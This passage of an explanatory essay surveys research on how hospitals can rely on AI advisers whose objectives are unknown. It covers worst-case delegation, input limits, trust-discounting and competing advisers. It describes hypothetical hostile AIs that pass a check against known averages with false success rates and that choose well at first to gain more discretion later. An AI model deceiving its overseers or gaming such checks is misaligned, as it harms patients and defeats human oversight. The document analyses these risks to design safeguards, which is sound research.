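Stensrud and colleagues give a historical example of the third kind of patient. In the nineteenth century, doctors sent women who expected difficult births to prestigious teaching hospitals. The physicians there often came straight from autopsies without washing their hands, and many of the women died of infection. Some would have been safer if their doctors had not sent them there.

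The researchers applied the method to 13,011 patients whom doctors had assessed for intensive care in British hospitals. Of these patients, 86% survived for seven days. The researchers estimated that 93% would have survived under the best rule based on three recorded characteristics, and 97% under a rule that also used the doctor's intention. But the 95% confidence intervals ran from 40% to 100% and from 77% to 100%, respectively, so the data do not establish that either rule would have led to better survival than the doctors' decisions.

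The intervals are wide partly because the estimates relied on a natural experiment. When intensive care units were fuller than usual, they admitted fewer patients promptly. The analysis assumes that a full unit affects survival only by delaying admission. This assumption would be wrong if staff in full units also gave worse care.

In theory, a rule that uses the doctor's intention is at least as good on average as both the doctor's own decisions and the best rule based on the records. This guarantee no longer holds if doctors start forming or reporting their intentions differently. For example, a doctor who learns that the software reverses decisions for the third kind of patient may start deciding differently for those patients, and reversing the new decisions would be a mistake. The rule also applies to groups of patients, so it can't show whether a particular override was right.

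### Separating bad advice from a bad response

If doctors with the software make worse decisions than doctors without it, the advice may be misaligned, or sound advice may have put too much pressure on them. A trial can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test how doctors respond to advice, a designer could give them all the same advice but ask a random half to record their own decision before seeing it. Since the advice is the same, any difference between the groups' final decisions must come from how doctors used it.

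To test the objective, the designer could randomly vary the threshold while keeping the predictions and the display the same. Suppose doctors treating patients like Anna see recommendations based on a threshold of either 10% or 50%. If their decisions serve those patients better with the 10% threshold, the weights behind the 50% threshold were causing harm. If the decisions are the same, the weights may still be wrong, because the doctors may have ignored both versions.

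The trial must also score decisions by what the patient wants. The sepsis experts judged which treatments would help a patient medically, but nobody asked how the patient weighed survival against disability or a longer stay in intensive care. The software's low score therefore shows that its advice was often medically poor in those cases, but not that it had the wrong objective. The software searched for the treatment with the lowest risk of death, and may have had data on too few comparable patients to find it.

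## Relying on an AI whose objective is unknown

A hospital often has to decide how far to rely on an AI before anyone has tested what its recommendations favour. The hospital may know only how often a treatment works in broad groups of patients, and hope that the AI can tell which patients in each group will benefit. An AI that can do this can also identify the patients for whom the treatment will fail. Fudenberg and Liang ask how much discretion to give an AI that may either share the designer's objective or choose whatever is worst for that objective.

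The case of a hostile AI shows how bad the results could get under any objective. Considering it doesn't mean assuming that the AI is malicious, and an AI trained on a poor proxy for the decision maker's objective would rarely do as much harm.

### Checking an AI's report against known averages

The September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper shows how a harmful AI could pass an obvious safeguard, a check of its predictions against established data. Suppose a treatment works for 40% of patients, and the AI also sees each patient's result on a new blood test, which is positive for 40% of patients. The designer doesn't know how the test relates to the treatment, so the AI reports a success rate for each result. As before, a successful treatment scores 1, a failed one −1 and no treatment 0, so the designer treats everyone whose reported chance of success is at least half.

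In the extreme case, the treatment works for everyone with a positive result and for nobody else:

| Test result | Share of patients | Success rate in an honest report | Success rate in a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Negative | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| All patients | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The designer treats the 40% who benefit if the report is honest, for an average payoff of +0.4 per patient, and the 60% who don't benefit if it is false, for an average payoff of −0.6. Both reports match the known average, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%.

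The designer could expose the false report if they knew the separate success rates for patients with positive and negative blood tests. A trial that recorded the test results would provide these rates, but without one, the designer is relying on the AI for them.

Checking the average still limits the damage when the treatment works for few patients. Suppose it works for 30% of patients and 30% test positive. To get the designer to treat the 70% who test negative, the AI would have to report a success rate of at least half for them. That would imply an overall average of at least 35%, and the designer would notice the discrepancy. The worst the AI can do is have the designer treat 30% of patients whom the treatment won't help, for a payoff of −0.3.

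A designer can get similar protection by giving the AI only facts that single out a small share of patients. In the first example, suppose the new fact applies to just under 20% of patients. The AI can't get the other 80% treated without exceeding the known average, so the payoff is about +0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. Compared with the original blood test, this halves the possible gain but cuts the possible loss by two-thirds.

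### Fixing the treatment rate

In the June 2026 version of the model, the AI no longer reports success rates. The designer divides patients into groups with known success rates and fixes the share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses which patients to treat. If the designer fixes the treatment rate at 40% in the first example, the worst payoff improves from −0.6 to −0.4 and the best stays at +0.4. Fudenberg and Liang show that asking for a report without fixing the treatment rate never gives the designer better options. A fixed rate is also easy to check, because the designer can count treated patients without judging each decision.

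The designer compares arrangements by two numbers. The best-case payoff assumes that the AI is aligned and that its inputs are as useful as they could be. The worst-case payoff assumes that the AI is hostile and that its inputs let it do as much harm as possible. The frontier consists of the arrangements for which no alternative improves one number without worsening the other. To choose among them, the designer gives the worst case a weight η between 0 and 1:

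score = η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

At one end of the frontier, the designer ignores the AI and treats everyone in a group if the success rate is above half and nobody if it is below. At the other end, the designer gives the AI as much discretion as could be useful. If the inputs might reveal anything, giving the AI more discretion lowers the worst-case payoff by as much as it raises the best-case payoff. For a group with a 40% success rate, treating 40% of patients gives payoffs of +0.4 in the best case and −0.4 in the worst, and treating 10% gives +0.1 and −0.1. A lower treatment rate reduces the possible loss and the possible gain in the same proportion. The designer should therefore rely on the AI only if η is below one half, whatever the group's success rate.

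### Limiting what the inputs can reveal

A designer can reduce the harm a hostile AI could do by limiting how much its inputs reveal. In the model, the designer sets lower and upper limits on any patient's chance of success, given what the AI can see. With a lower limit of one third, for example, the inputs can't identify a patient whose chance is below one third, so a hostile AI can't fill its places entirely with patients who are certain not to benefit.

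Fudenberg and Liang work through an example with a group whose success rate is 4/9 and a designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. In such a group of 180 patients, the treatment would work for 80 and fail for 100. Each payoff below is the number of successes minus the number of failures.

| Limits on the chance of success | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
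| 0 to 1 | 80 | +80 | −80 | −20 |
| 0 to 1 | 30 | +30 | −30 | −7.5 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 60 | +20 | −20 | −5 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 30 | +30 | −10 | +5 |

With unrestricted inputs and 80 places, the score is −20, or −1/9 per patient. Treating fewer people reduces the loss but can't make the score positive, so this designer would do better ignoring the AI and treating nobody, which scores 0. With a lower limit of 1/3 and a treatment rate of 1/6, at least 10 of the 30 treated patients benefit even if the AI is hostile. The score is then +5, or +1/36 per patient, which is the best this designer can do.

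The treatment rate follows from the limits. If p is the group's success rate,

share to treat = (p − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the largest share of patients who could all have the highest permitted chance of success. In the example, it is (4/9 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/6.

The example also shows why the best limits are asymmetric. When the treatment fails for most patients, the default is to treat nobody, so a useful AI has to find the people who will benefit. Evidence that someone is certain to benefit helps it find them. Lowering the upper limit from 1 to 2/3 would make each choice less reliable and require more patients to be treated, so the score would fall from +5 to −5. Evidence that someone is certain not to benefit mainly helps a hostile AI, so the designer limits that evidence instead.

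The 2025 version of the paper gives a possible example of such inputs for cardiac ablation, a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. Some patterns in a patient's episodes might be strong evidence that the procedure is needed, while no pattern would be strong evidence that it isn't.

When the treatment works for most patients, the limits are reversed. The default is to treat everyone, so a useful AI has to find the people to leave out. Suppose 210 of 300 patients would benefit, and the designer sets an upper limit of 75% and no lower limit. The formula gives 280 places, so the AI leaves out 20 people. At best, the treatment would have failed for all 20, a gain of 20 compared with treating everyone. At worst, 15 would have benefited and 5 would not, a loss of 10. Without the upper limit, the AI could leave out 20 people who were all certain to benefit.

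The right limit depends on the designer's caution. For groups with a success rate below half, the best lower limit is

lower limit = 1 − √((1 − p) / 2η)

as long as this is between 0 and p. For the group of 180, the designer should leave the inputs unrestricted if η is below about 28%. The limit then rises with η, reaching 1/3 at 5/8. When η reaches 90%, the limit equals the group's own success rate, so the inputs reveal nothing and the designer stops relying on the AI.

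### Choosing which groups to leave to the AI

As designers give more weight to the worst case, they should stop relying on the AI, starting with the groups whose success rates are furthest from one half. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the success rates are 4/9 for ages 18 to 39, 7/10 for ages 40 to 75, and 1/10 for those over 75.

Among those over 75, the lower limit can't be higher than 10%, because a group's average can't be below its minimum. For each patient treated, the best payoff is 1 and the worst, even with the strictest useful limit, is close to 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. Relying on the AI is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − η) × 1 is greater than η × 0.8, so η must be below 56%.

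In the youngest group, the lower limit can rise to almost 4/9. A hostile AI then has to choose patients whose chances are nearly even, so the worst payoff is only about −0.11 per patient treated. In the middle group, the AI chooses whom to leave out, and the upper limit can fall to almost 70%. Wrongly leaving someone out then lowers the payoff by about 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

| Age group | Success rate | Smallest worst-case loss for each possible gain of 1 | Weight on the worst case at which reliance ends |
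|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 39 | 44% | 0.11 | 90% |
| 40 to 75 | 70% | 0.40 | 71% |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.80 | 56% |

In general, reliance ends at a weight of 1 / (1 + 2 × |p − 1/2|). The order of the three groups depends on the designer's ability to limit the inputs. If the inputs were unrestricted, reliance would end at a weight of one half for all three.

Relying on an AI can also mean letting it decide very little. With a weight of 80%, the model still recommends using the AI for the youngest group, but only to choose about 6% of patients for treatment. The score is then about 0.3 per 100 patients, so the cost of running the software could easily outweigh the benefit.

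### Testing the assumptions

Most of the misaligned systems described earlier were not fully hostile. Software that predicts cost selects many patients who are ill, and an AI built to increase revenue might choose patients for reasons unrelated to benefit. If that AI filled the 30 places in the example this way, about 13 treatments would succeed and 17 would fail, for a payoff of about −3, much better than the worst case of −10. The worst case is still a valid guarantee because it covers every way of filling the places, but a designer who focuses on it may reject software that would have helped.

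Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses this case by weighing an AI's values against its accuracy and the options available to the AI. Delegating every kind of problem to an AI requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating one specific kind can be worthwhile even if the AI is significantly misaligned.

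The best case assumes both that the AI is aligned and that its inputs are as useful as the limits allow. If the inputs reveal nothing about who will benefit, even an aligned AI can only fill its 30 places at random, again for a payoff of about −3. The 2025 version suggests that a designer could read the weight on the worst case as the probability that the AI is misaligned. On that reading, a positive score implies an average gain only if the inputs are also that useful. The researchers acknowledge that their model ties uncertainty about the AI's alignment to uncertainty about its inputs, and they suggest separating the two.

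The model also assumes that the designer knows each group's success rate. If success means clearing an infection that a laboratory can detect, good records may be enough. If it means that the patient does better with the treatment than without it, the success rate in the earlier trial, where 60% recovered with treatment and 40% without, could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A designer would not know whether this group's rate was above or below half, or by how much.

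Knowing the limits on the inputs is harder still, because the designer has to be sure that no combination of inputs could identify a patient with a chance below one third, while knowing little else about how the inputs relate to the outcome. If a medical image reveals more than expected, the actual lower limit could be 0. The worst case for the 30 patients would then be −30 instead of −10, and the score would fall from +5 to −7.5. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as the designer's free choice, and suggest that later work derive them from the data.

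The scores also assume that a successful treatment is exactly as good as a failed one is bad. The researchers extend the model to unequal stakes, which can change the order in which reliance on the AI ends for different groups. Suppose a success matters four times as much as a failure, so the treatment threshold is 20%. The group over 75 has a success rate of 10%, which is now close to the threshold, and reliance for that group ends at a weight of 89% instead of 56%. For the group aged 40 to 75, it ends at 29% instead of 71%. The extension doesn't give the best limits for groups whose success rate is between the threshold and one half, such as the youngest group in this example. Patients like Anna, who has a 10% threshold and a 30% risk of infection, would also fall in that range.

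The designer in the model makes one decision and never learns from the results. In practice, a hospital could count how many of the first 30 treatments succeeded. An aligned AI with ideal inputs would produce 30 successes, random choices about 13, and a hostile AI possibly as few as 10. A high count would be strong evidence that the AI's choices were useful, but a low one could easily result from uninformative inputs. A hostile AI might also choose well at first to gain more discretion later. Fudenberg and Liang suggest studying how a designer should weigh the information gained from early use against the harm it might do. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a related problem in which some agents are honest and others strategic, and a user updates their trust based on reports and results.

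### Advice with a known chance of being truthful

A doctor can treat an AI's output as advice instead of letting the AI choose patients. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision maker who knows the probability that an adviser is truthful and wants protection against anything the adviser might say if it is not. They prove that the best policy is to accept moderate reports as stated and replace extreme ones with the nearest report the decision maker trusts.

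In one medical example, a doctor is deciding whether to order another test. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy before the doctor and the AI consider their separate evidence, and the two mistakes are equally bad. If there is a 75% chance that the AI is truthful, the doctor should trust the probabilities it reports between about 36% and 64%. If the chance that it is truthful is 90%, the range widens to about 24% to 76%. If that chance is 50% or lower, the doctor should ignore the AI.

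Suppose the doctor's own evidence suggests a 30% chance of illness and the AI reports 95%. If the doctor takes the report at face value, the combined probability is about 89%, so the doctor would order the test. But if there is a 75% chance that the AI is truthful, the doctor should treat its report as 64%. The combined probability is then 43%, and the doctor shouldn't order the test. The discount is this large because an honest AI seldom has strong enough evidence to report 95%, while a misaligned one can do so whenever it would cause the most damage.

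This policy limits strong evidence in both directions, while Fudenberg and Liang allow the AI's inputs to be conclusive in one direction. They differ because an adviser can claim to be certain without having any evidence. Restricting inputs limits what an AI can find out about patients, so a hostile AI can't get around the limit with a false claim.

If there are only two options and the decision maker has no evidence of their own, the best policy is usually to trust the adviser completely or not at all. Imagine an adviser that knows for certain whether each patient with a sore throat has a streptococcal infection. Without advice, Anna should take antibiotics at her 30% risk, for an expected gain of 2.0. If the adviser is truthful with probability q and otherwise always recommends the wrong option, following it gives her

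2.7q − 0.7(1 − q)

This is greater than 2.0 only if q is above 79%. Ben should go without antibiotics by default, and following the adviser is better for him if q is above 70%. An adviser with a q between 70% and 79% is therefore trustworthy enough for Ben but not for the other patient.

Advice can be useful at much lower levels of trust when there are more possible answers. Suppose ten diagnoses are equally likely, and an adviser that knows the right one names it 20% of the time. Even if it lies the rest of the time, its answer is right twice as often as a guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that in some problems with N possible answers, advice can help whenever the adviser is truthful with probability above 1/N.

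All these results require a known probability of truthfulness. A doctor can't work this out from an adviser's confidence, and a record of accurate advice in routine cases may be weak evidence about cases in which the adviser's objective conflicts with the patient's. The model also assumes that the doctor knows how often an honest adviser would make each report.

### Competing advisers

A doctor who can't find an aligned adviser might still benefit from consulting several misaligned ones. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours treatments that help the patient, but gives extra weight to its sponsor's drug.

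Suppose drug A is worth 6 points to a patient and drug B is worth 8, and each model adds 3 points to its sponsor's drug.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 6 | 8 |
| Score in company A's model | 9 | 8 |
| Score in company B's model | 6 | 11 |
| Average of the two models | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Company A's model prefers the worse drug. But the average score for each drug is 1.5 points above its value to the patient, so the two biases cancel out. More generally, the researchers require some weighted average of the advisers' objectives, plus a constant, to be within a small error ε of the user's objective for every option and every state of the world.

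They assume that each provider commits to how its model will behave, and that the user knows these commitments and responds in their own best interest. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can do better by changing its model alone. They prove that in two versions of the game, the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, losing at most 2ε. In one version, the user consults every model, and a single aligned model could teach the user which option is best. In the other, the user evaluates all the models and uses only the best one.

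The proof relies on the providers' self-interest. If users were doing much worse than they would with an aligned adviser, switching to aligned advice would raise the weighted average of the providers' objectives. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation would not be an equilibrium. In the example, company B gains by telling doctors that its drug is better.

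This protection can fail when nobody profits from the best option. Suppose both drugs are worth 8 but no treatment is worth 9, and doctors who don't know this prescribe each drug half the time. Each company's objective averages (11 + 8)/2, or 9.5, when doctors prescribe the drugs, and 9 when they prescribe nothing, so neither company has a reason to tell doctors that patients would do better without treatment. Adding another drug company's model would not help, but adding one from an insurer that saves money when patients go untreated might. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the companies agree to change their models together, since a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one company changing its model alone.

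Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a person's values better than any single model. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt for a language model and compared the resulting scores with a target. For 1,000 ethical scenarios, the target was the same model's answers to the original prompt, and for films it was people's average ratings. The best weighted mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single variation for the ethical scenarios, and 71% to 75% less for the films. A simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single variation. A doctor who follows the majority of several models may therefore not get the benefit of combining them.

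The researchers needed examples of the target scores to find the right weights. A hospital would need to know what its patients value before it could combine several models' recommendations this way. It would also need to know this to choose a single model after a trial period, because it would have to measure how well each model served patients' objectives. If it instead compared the models by cost, users' ratings or agreement with past prescriptions, the providers would compete to do well on that proxy.
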